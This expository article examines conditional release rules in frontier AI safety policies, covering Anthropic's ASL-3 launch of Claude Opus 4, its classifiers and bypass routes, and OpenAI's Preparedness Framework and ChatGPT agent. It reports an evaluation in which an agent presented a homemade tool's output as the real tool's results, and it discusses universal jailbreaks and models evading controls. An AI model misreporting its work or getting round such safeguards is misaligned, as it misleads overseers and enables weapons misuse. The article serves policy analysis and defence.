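# Conditional Release Rules for AI Models: Requiring Safeguards Instead of Blocking Release

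## Stop-ship rules and conditional release rules

A release gate is a check that a product must pass before its maker ships it. Companies that build general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run these checks before major releases, and since 2023 many have published the rules they use to decide. A stop-ship rule blocks a release when a test result is bad enough, regardless of what protections the company could add. A conditional release rule lets a company release a model with a dangerous ability if the safeguards the company specified in advance are in place by the release. Most published AI policies are conditional, and people who worry about catastrophic misuse disagree about whether such rules restrain releases.

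In the policies' shared vocabulary, a capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which the developer must provide more protection. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance that such an ability causes harm. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking who holds an account, monitoring use, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make it work) from theft.

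What a safeguard can do depends on the deployment surface, the form in which people get the model. With chat or an API (a connection through which other software sends the model requests), the model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can monitor traffic, tighten a filter or close an account. In an agentic product, the model takes actions itself, such as browsing, running code or using someone's accounts. The developer usually still hosts the model, but its actions can cause harm as well as its answers. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, run and retrain, and can't monitor or recall the copies afterward.

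### Defects and abilities

The stop-ship rule comes from ordinary product engineering, where it works well. Under *Release Blockers*, the guidelines of the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, Chromium engineers grade each bug by its severity and by the share of users who will encounter it. A critical bug, such as one that leaks user data, blocks every version that contains it until someone deals with it, even if fewer than 5% of users would encounter it. Such a bug can delay a release by a week or more, according to Apache OpenOffice Wiki's *Showstopper*, but users lose nothing else when it is fixed, because nobody wanted the bug. A bug in a feature that is off by default never blocks a Chromium release, because engineers can leave the feature off.

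An ability is a different sort of finding because it can be useful as well as dangerous. Much of what would help someone build a biological weapon would also help with medical research, and in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, expected models to gain both abilities together. Computer security has the same problem, since defenders and attackers both start by finding the flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats, which both a public health official and a terrorist might want to know.

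Engineers also have no reliable way to remove an ability from a model. They can try to filter the relevant material out of the training data. But Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, pointed out that it is hard to find all of it, that removing it may make the model worse at biology in general, and that the filtering has to happen before a training run that is very expensive to repeat. Bengio and colleagues report that "unlearning" methods, which try to suppress knowledge after training, are fragile and can damage other abilities. Training a model to refuse requests leaves the knowledge in place. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, judged that further training could almost certainly remove refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost.

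Some removal is possible if developers filter the training data. Bengio and colleagues also report that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, and that it seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A developer can therefore build a model with little knowledge of virology, if it decides to early enough and accepts the lost capabilities. But it must make that decision months before the release gate, so filtering can't help a team that already has a finished model and a worrying test result.

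The test result is less certain than a bug report. Engineers can usually reproduce a bug, but evaluators infer a dangerous ability from tasks that are mostly easier than real-world ones. Karnofsky expected that nobody would ever fully rule out such an ability in a given model, because better prompts, further training or new tools might bring out more than the tests did. In 2025, several developers responded to this uncertainty by applying a threshold's safeguards because they could not rule out that the model had crossed it, which can be called precautionary activation.

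So a flat stop on an ability has no natural end. Chromium's hold ends when the bug is gone, but a hold on a model that could help build a weapon ends only if the developer trains a less knowledgeable model or defences elsewhere improve. Anthropic explicitly allowed for the second possibility in 2023, when it said that progress in biological or cyber defences could lower the level of protection a model requires.

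### The conditional rule

Take a model *m*, a deployment surface *d* and one kind of danger, such as help with biological weapons. Write *C*(*m*) for the model's ability in that domain, *T* for the capability threshold, *S*(*m*, *d*) for the strength of the safeguards around the model on that surface, and *R*(*T*) for the standard of protection that the policy demands at the threshold. The developer may release *m* on *d* only if

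*C*(*m*) < *T*  or  *S*(*m*, *d*) ≥ *R*(*T*).

If a policy has several thresholds, a model must pass the test for each one. A stop-ship rule differs from a conditional release rule only in that it doesn't allow a model that crosses a threshold to be released with safeguards.

Written this way, the rule still forbids release if the model has reached the threshold and its safeguards fall short. Unlike a stop-ship rule, it lets the developer improve the safeguards and try again without making the model less capable. The surface *d* appears only in the second half of the rule, so the same model can pass as a chat product and fail as a download.

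The rule also makes release depend on whether the safeguards are good enough, rather than on how capable the model is, once a model crosses the threshold. Later models tend to be more capable than earlier ones, so after one of a developer's models has crossed a threshold, most of its later flagship models will probably cross it too, and the capability test will no longer distinguish one release from another. The policy then depends mainly on *R*(*T*), which developers have found the hardest part to write down and have since judged in quite different ways.

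Anthropic's 2023 policy separated the capability test from the safeguard test. In the capability test, evaluators were to ignore refusals and measure what the underlying model could do with the best available prompting, tools and a small amount of extra training. In the safeguard test, they were to turn on all safeguards and attack the product as it would ship. World-class experts would red-team it for at least "many dozens of hours" per topic, trying to get help with causing a catastrophe, and the release could go ahead only if they failed. The policy applied this test to each form of access separately, and Anthropic conceded that it might be "difficult or impossible" to pass if the company released the weights or let customers retrain the model without supervision.

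The Emirati technology group G42 later adopted a compact version, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. Each of its thresholds has a required level of deployment protection and a required level of security. G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the deployment level, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the security level. Separating the two rules makes sense because an unreleased model can still do harm if someone steals it.

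### Origins, 2023 to 2024

The idea took its present form in September 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, defined a responsible scaling policy as one that states which abilities a developer could handle with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up models until those protections improved. In METR's biological weapons example, a developer that could not stop users from getting the model's help with such weapons would have to keep everyone, including its own staff, from using it. METR also suggested that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause if a model's abilities were so extreme that no one knew what adequate protection would look like. The conditional rule would then work as a stop-ship rule, because no one could yet meet its condition.

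Anthropic had put its own policy into effect a week earlier, with advice from METR. The policy set up AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models required a level it could not yet comply with, and to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause. The higher levels were not yet defined, but Anthropic promised to define level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. It has since rewritten the policy several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.1.

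OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a rule that sounds much more like a stop-ship rule. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four risk areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below. For weapons, a "medium" model gave experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat, and "high" included models that gave the same help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field.

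The ceiling, however, applied to the score *after* mitigation. OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on versions of a model with and without protections, and to base the release decision on the score with protections. A model that first scored high had to wait until mitigations brought it back to medium. The document gives the example of a model with "high" powers of persuasion that is released once safeguards have lowered its score. OpenAI added that limiting deployment to trusted parties might count as a mitigation. This was therefore also a conditional rule, but its pass mark was a grade on a published scale, which gives outsiders something to check when a developer reports its grade.

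OpenAI (2025) still described the medium ceiling as its rule in February 2025. Two months later, it published a new framework, under which it does not deploy models above the "high" threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized" (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Release still depends on safeguards, but the test is now a judgement about whether they reduce risk enough, rather than a risk grade.

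The idea gained semi-official standing between the publication of those two OpenAI documents. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and to develop or deploy a model only if it assessed that the risk remaining with safeguards working would stay below them. If no mitigation could achieve that, the companies committed not to develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments are voluntary, each company makes its own assessments, and companies may change their approaches later if they publicly explain why.

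Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, stated the general version most clearly in September 2024. An if-then commitment, as he uses the term, has the form "if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also commits to delaying deployment, development or both, if needed, so that the mitigations are ready in time, though people tend to leave this part out when they repeat the first.

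Karnofsky's main example shows how important the delay provision is. The trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious person with no special expertise a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Such a person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months. A developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it. Karnofsky added that this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before the model reaches the trigger. He saw a case for a flat prohibition on open weights above the threshold, but left the matter open because open models also have large benefits. He disclosed that he is married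 to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

All twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 described safeguards for deployment, but three of them, from Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA, did not set out conditions for halting it. A policy that lists safeguards without such conditions only describes good practice, because it does not stop a release when the safeguards are not ready.

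### A worked example

Some arithmetic makes the dependence on the surface easier to see. The numbers below are illustrative and describe no real model. Suppose that one model can give real help with a serious crime, and that the developer estimates the yearly harm on each surface as

yearly harm = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance that a success causes serious harm.

The result is the expected number of serious harms in a year, and the developer has set its limit at 0.01, or one in a hundred years.

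| Surface | Attempts a year | Share past the safeguards | Chance that a success causes serious harm | Yearly harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 200 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.004 | Passes |
| Agentic product | 200 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.016 | Fails |
| Open weights | 200 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | Fails |

The API passes with some room to spare. The agentic product has the same filters and faces the same 200 attempts, but each success is four times as dangerous because an agent can carry out steps that a chat user would have to do alone. To ship it, the developer has to cut the share of attempts that succeed from 0.02 to 0.0125 or less, since 200 × 0.0125 × 0.004 equals the limit of 0.01. As supporters of the conditional rule intend, the developer delays the release and the engineers know how much they have to improve the safeguards.

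With open weights the share is 1, because a user can retrain away the model's refusals and run it without any filter, so improving the filters doesn't help. The developer could pass only by making the model itself less useful to criminals, cutting the last factor from 0.001 to 0.00005. Doing that would satisfy the capability half of the rule.

A stop-ship rule that ignored the safeguards would set the share to 1 everywhere. The API would then score 0.2 and the agentic product 0.8, so the developer could release neither. In this example, the two rules differ in practice only on whether the developer can release the API, and the case for releasing it depends on the figure of 0.02. That figure would no longer hold if someone found a universal jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse across many kinds of harmful request. For as long as the jailbreak worked,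 the share on the API would be close to 1 and the yearly rate close to 0.2, twenty times the limit.

The inputs are also uncertain. If each of the three could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27, while the API's result is only two and a half times below the limit. This may be one reason developers avoid such calculations. Bengio and colleagues found that company frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit numerical risk limits. Outsiders have proposed some. For example, *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, includes a yearly risk of one in 10,000 among the figures a company might choose for a high threshold, with the next threshold down set a hundred times lower. But those figures apply to the risk before mitigation, so a developer could use them to decide when it needs safeguards,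 not how good the safeguards have to be.

### The case for and the case against

The main argument for conditional rules is that they keep the benefits of a model when the developer can contain the danger. In a companion paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) counted the delay of useful applications as a real drawback, so he wanted thresholds only where there is a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He left out dangers such as fraud because he thought banks would probably adapt after the first incidents.

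Conditional rules also reward preparation. A developer that knows which safeguards it will need can start on them a year ahead, and a developer that finishes early gets to ship. Anthropic made this point when it announced its policy in 2023, describing the solution of safety problems as "a way to unlock further scaling". The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* goes further and treats the policies as the concrete form of a pause, in contrast to general calls for one that leave open when it would start or end. There is a related point about honesty that seems to me at least as important, but it is an inference

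 from incentives rather than a finding. Developers mostly grade their own models. Under a stop-ship rule, a test that finds a dangerous ability costs the company its release, which is a strong reason not to look hard. Under a conditional rule the same result costs it some engineering, so it can better afford to admit that a model may have crossed the line.

The first objection to conditional release rules concerns the same incentive. A company that can't release a model with a dangerous ability has good reason to keep that ability out, for instance by filtering the training data. If it can release the model by adding safeguards, it has less reason to keep the ability out. The incentive is weaker still if the standard amounts to a list of measures that a rich company can always complete, because the policy will then sometimes delay releases but never stop one.

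*Taking control*, a policy paper from October 2023, argues that the safeguards these policies call for do not exist, and that nobody outside the companies oversees or enforces their promises. The objection about safeguards was hard to answer at the time. Even Karnofsky accepted a year later that users could still jailbreak the leading models into helping with nearly any task. This objection is somewhat weaker now. Bengio and colleagues found that the success rate of attacks on safeguards had been falling but remained relatively high.

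The other main complaint is that both the risk threshold and the standard for safeguards leave developers room for discretion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* observes that Anthropic's 2023 threshold depended on a "substantial" increase in risk, which the company did not define, and that developers have a financial reason to interpret such words in their own favor because safeguards are expensive. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) collects similar complaints about OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance". A vague threshold would weaken a stop-ship rule just as much, but a conditional rule can also be vague about which safeguards are sufficient, and a company under commercial pressure can exploit vagueness in either place.

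Some policies also contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if rivals press ahead without them. METR proposed a demanding version in 2023. A developer could continue only after it had exhausted other ways of reducing the danger from its rivals, and it would have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. *Taking control* describes this as permission for a company to break its policy at its own discretion. Anthropic's first policy was stricter on a related point. When the company measured how much risk a model added, it would not count other companies' language models as part of the baseline, because otherwise each developer could justify its release by pointing to the previous one.

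Supporters concede much of this. METR and Karnofsky both wrote that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that regulation would have to follow. The Federation of American Scientists judged the policies worth having on balance but warned that they might make regulation seem less urgent. Supporters and critics still disagree about how developers behave when meeting a threshold's requirements would delay a launch. If the supporters are right, there should be releases that were held until safeguards were ready and safeguards that withstood attacks by outsiders, whereas the critics would expect standards that changed shortly before a launch and safeguards that failed within days of one.

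## Claude Opus 4, released through chat and API under stronger safeguards

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 through its chat product and its API. It was the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The relevant threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic measures that help against what the same people could do with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year.

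Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this, but its policy requires it to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, stayed below the threshold but improved on some of the tests. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to prepare the stricter protections for its next top model, whether or not that model turned out to need them.

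### Why Anthropic could not rule the threshold out

Most of the evidence concerned biology. Anthropic reported in the Opus 4 system card, the document of test results released with the model, that it ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks but shared only high-level results.

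The most direct test was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team chose for comparison because it is the easiest alternative to get. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a less capable model from the same launch), and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Every participant still made critical errors.

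Anthropic had decided that an improvement of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was 2.53 times, which is within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That seems right for such a small trial. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have been a 2.8-times improvement. Anthropic reported a spread of 13 percentage points either side of the control group's average, so a difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

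The other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the path to a weapon. In two long tasks, the model worked through the steps of acquiring a virus on its own. A score below 0.5 would rule out that it had crossed the threshold, and a score above 0.8 would be evidence that it had. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat human experts on only 17, below Anthropic's bar of 27 and Sonnet 3.7's score of 18. Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

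Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven companies with a human uplift trial. But the participants only wrote plans and did no laboratory work, and Anthropic conceded that a text-based trial is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also takes materials, persistence and hands-on skill. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) started from the Opus 4 decision and asked whether such tests capture the danger at all.

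### What ASL-3 requires

ASL-3 has a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard requires Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic must map the likely routes to misuse, build several layers of defense, have experts attack the product, fix jailbreaks promptly and monitor how well these measures work. It must also set terms for trusted users and cover any partner that hosts the model. The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state programs that specifically target Anthropic.

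"Robust" has no numerical definition, so Anthropic had to interpret it. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company took it to mean finding the most likely routes to harm and putting "significant obstacles" in their way. It acknowledged that the standard could also be read as requiring protection against unlikely routes, or safeguards that never fail, but rejected those readings as disproportionate. Anthropic therefore decided how demanding the standard was in the same report in which it argued that its safeguards met it.

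The argument depends heavily on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrates on universal jailbreaks that work well and stay available, and doesn't try to block single facts that anyone can look up. It predicted that such a jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. In the worked example above, if a day's access were enough, a jailbreak that lets every attempt through on one day in ten would raise the API's yearly harm from 0.004 to about 0.024, more than twice the limit. The increase would be much smaller if an attacker needed weeks of help. Anthropic admitted it was not confident about this, since a novice might get a good plan quickly and carry it out without the model. Its own uplift trial gives some grounds for that worry, because people who had an unguarded Opus 4 for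 no more than two days scored two and a half times as high as the control group.

### The classifiers

Anthropic's main safeguard is a pair of classifiers, separate language models that read what a user sends and what Claude writes, and stop the exchange if they detect help with a weapon. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model writes example questions and answers for each kind. These are then translated, paraphrased and disguised, and engineers train the classifiers on the results. The output classifier scores an answer as Claude writes it and can cut it off partway. At launch, Anthropic aimed the classifiers only at biological weapons, although the threshold covers four kinds of weapon.

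Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, gathered early evidence by inviting 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. The researchers tested this version only with automated attacks, so they had not yet shown that one system could both withstand human attackers and be practical to use.

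A public challenge then produced universal jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight chemical weapons questions, and that four of them got past the classifiers on all eight, each taking at least 33 hours. Anthropic warned that the classifiers in the finished product might be easier to beat because they were smaller and set to refuse fewer harmless requests.

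Anthropic relied largely on automated tests for the release candidates. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples that combined known jailbreak methods with 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system. On two outside question sets, the rates were 64.6% and 72.3%. Anthropic didn't expect the classifiers to block everything in those sets, because their makers had deliberately left out the most hazardous questions.

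Anthropic also tested how much a successful jailbreak would help an attacker. It divided 24 people with no biology background into three equal groups and asked each person to plan how to acquire a virus. Those who used the guarded model with an expert's jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet, while those with an unguarded model did significantly better. With eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would help as little.

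Later work supports that warning. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Opus 4 on a set of graduate-level science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 49% with one jailbreak method and 32.3% with another. Jailbreaks seem to make a model less useful, but the size of the effect varies so much that attackers can probably find methods that reduce its usefulness less.

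The same researchers found a more basic weakness in the original design, which checked questions and answers separately. Attackers could make each look harmless by itself. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that checks each answer together with its question. This worked better but took more compute, so they added a lighter first check on all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the first check uses signals inside Claude as it writes, which takes almost no extra compute.

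| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first, then full classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a check inside the model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

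A jailbreak counts as serious here if it gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found one in about 1,736 hours of testing the final version, so the discovery rate for that version is very uncertain. Nobody got all eight answers. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the previous system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The evidence that the safeguards became less burdensome is firmer. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, a developer has a weaker excuse for leaving the protection out.

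### The other safeguards

Many of the refusals affect biologists, which an average refusal rate does not show. Anthropic therefore built access controls that exempt vetted customers from some of the classifiers' actions.

Anthropic's bug bounty gives people a financial reason to report ways around the safeguards. It pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic estimates that a skilled attacker who needs 50 hours to find a good one would earn $520 an hour. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and runs slower, stronger classifiers over past traffic, within the limits of its privacy and data retention rules.

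When a jailbreak turns up, a language model writes many variations on it and engineers retrain the classifier on them. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming. Training on variations of the first half cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%, but also raised the rate of wrongful blocks on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. A new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes to make and an hour or two to evaluate, though Anthropic allows one to ten days for a typical fix and weeks or months for a deeper flaw.

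The remaining safeguards protect the model's weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the other safeguards. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees who want access to the weights need a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, this gives security staff time to notice a theft. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range expected under the standard.

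### Why the rule suits chat and API access

Anthropic can see the traffic, so it can look for jailbreaks that nobody reported. A new classifier applies to every user at once because nobody has an old copy of the product. A banned user may open another account, but someone who needs weeks of help has to avoid detection the whole time. Partners also host Claude on their own computers, where Anthropic applies the same classifiers and access controls but monitors use somewhat differently.

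If Anthropic finds that a model needs ASL-3 protections but can't provide them or an adequate stopgap, its policy is to withdraw the model and substitute a weaker one until the protections are in place. Quick repairs and the option of withdrawal make it reasonable to release a model behind filters that experts can sometimes beat.

### A security standard narrowed eight days before release

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the launch. It narrowed the range of insiders, employees who might steal the weights, that ASL-3 security must withstand. Until then, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", which a footnote defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access.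 The definition therefore depends on permissions rather than skill. Anthropic did not publish how many employees it covers.

Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights. A separate threshold for automated AI research also requires ASL-3 security, but Anthropic's main concern there is AI systems sabotaging work inside the company.

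The first argument is weaker than it looks because a single thief could give everyone a copy without safeguards. Anthropic considered this case in its safeguards report and judged it unlikely, partly because the weights are hard to steal. But the security standard exists to make them hard to steal.

The timing of the change is harder to defend than its substance. In the earlier notation, a developer can satisfy *S* ≥ *R* by raising *S* or by lowering *R*, and Anthropic lowered part of *R* just before it first had to meet the requirement. Its policy required the board to approve changes and the company to publish them before they took effect, but set no minimum time between a change and a release that relies on it. The public documents don't show whether Anthropic's security would have passed under the old wording. *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's launch announcement, listed protection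 against more sophisticated insiders among the things the company would continue to improve.

It was the second change in two months. On March 31, Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise to define the next safety level before it built a model that needed level 3, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. When Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had loosened earlier commitments. Anthropic did record both changes publicly, which allowed outsiders to object to them. The March version also added a higher weapons threshold, and Anthropic then checked Opus 4 against it.

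### Customers exempt from the classifiers

The exemptions for vetted customers are useful because a vaccine researcher, for example, may need answers that the classifiers would block. But they also create a way around the strongest safeguard. Someone planning an attack might get approved or steal an approved customer's API key (the password that software uses to reach the model). Anthropic included this route in its list of threats.

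Anthropic replied that several checks make the route unlikely to succeed. Staff vet each customer by hand, looking at whether the organization is legitimate, how secure its systems are and whether it has followed Anthropic's rules. Anthropic still monitors exempt customers, watches for leaked keys and can turn the classifiers back on. The policy requires such controls to provide "equivalent levels of assurance", but there is much less evidence for them than for the classifiers. Anthropic did not publish the number of exempt customers or any test in which someone tried to pass the vetting with a false story. The reliability of vetting became a more pressing question in 2026, when developers began to rely on vetted access for cybersecurity work.

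### A threshold that nobody declared crossed

Anthropic released Opus 4 without deciding whether it had crossed the threshold, and reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if it later concluded that the model had not. Version 2.2 of the policy, which applied until Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, set no deadline for deciding. A developer could therefore keep a model under the stricter standard indefinitely and never say publicly whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Governments would want to know this even if Anthropic guards Claude well, because another company may have a comparable model with weaker protection.

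Anthropic said that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, and that acting early would let it test and refine the protections before it needed them. Acting early was the cautious choice for the release itself. It also fits the argument that developers admit doubt more easily under a conditional rule, since Anthropic applied the stricter standard after an uplift result within its own acceptable range.

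Anthropic still decided for itself how much doubt was enough to require stronger safeguards. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two virus tasks, also between the score that rules the threshold out and the score that counts as crossing it. Anthropic released it under the ordinary ASL-2 standard, citing an uplift of only 1.70 times and Deloitte's finding that it performed much like Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic may well have been right about both models, but an outsider could not have predicted from its published limits alone which one would get the stronger safeguards.

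## ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, products that act for the user

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, two months after Anthropic released Opus 4. It can browse websites, run code and use a customer's accounts. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, writes and runs software and can work on one task for many hours. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI could not rule out that either product had crossed a threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards to both. The second release also led to a dispute over whether OpenAI's policy required safeguards against the model itself, as well as against the people who use it.

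### What High requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The Critical threshold covers models that introduce new kinds of threat, and it requires safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing the model.

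| Area | A model is High if it | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat | Before external deployment | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Makes attacks easier to scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
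| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | None listed | None listed |

Models rated High in any of the three areas also need security controls. A novice is anyone with basic technical training in a relevant field. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developer and user, for example by deceiving them or evading their controls.

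OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a model can't stay below the threshold just because rival chatbots offer the same help. When judging OpenAI's safeguards, however, its reviewers do consider how much risk other companies' models already create. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after confirming that a rival has released a High model without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

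OpenAI may deploy a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard the framework doesn't quantify. For each release, staff write a report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, with or without the group's advice, and OpenAI's board can reverse the decision.

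OpenAI later called its 2023 method, which graded models with their protections on, "flawed", probably because a model that refuses every test question gets a reassuring score even if attackers can easily get past the refusals. The new approach of examining each safeguard directly is more sensible, even though it no longer produces a published grade.

### ChatGPT agent

No single test result put ChatGPT agent over the biology threshold. OpenAI explained in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across even if none looked important by itself. This is a good reason for precaution, because a developer that asks only whether each model is much more dangerous than the last could cross a threshold without noticing. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would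 have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the product without such safeguards. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the precaution as an example for other developers.

The product combined tools that OpenAI had mostly offered separately. It could research a question across many websites, operate a browser by clicking and typing, run code in a terminal, and read a customer's files through services such as Google Drive.

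SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested what these tools added to a version without refusals. The agent did better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on tasks that depended on finding and combining sources, and about as well on other tasks. SecureBio chose ten expert questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Two virologists also found that the agent was better than earlier models at handling single requests that combined background research, experimental design and practical help.

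The ability to run code helped less consistently. The agent got a perfect score in nearly every run of a DNA design task that required it to write a program. In another task, it failed to install a specialist tool, wrote its own substitute and presented the output as the real tool's results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the agent and thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience. But it still made mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

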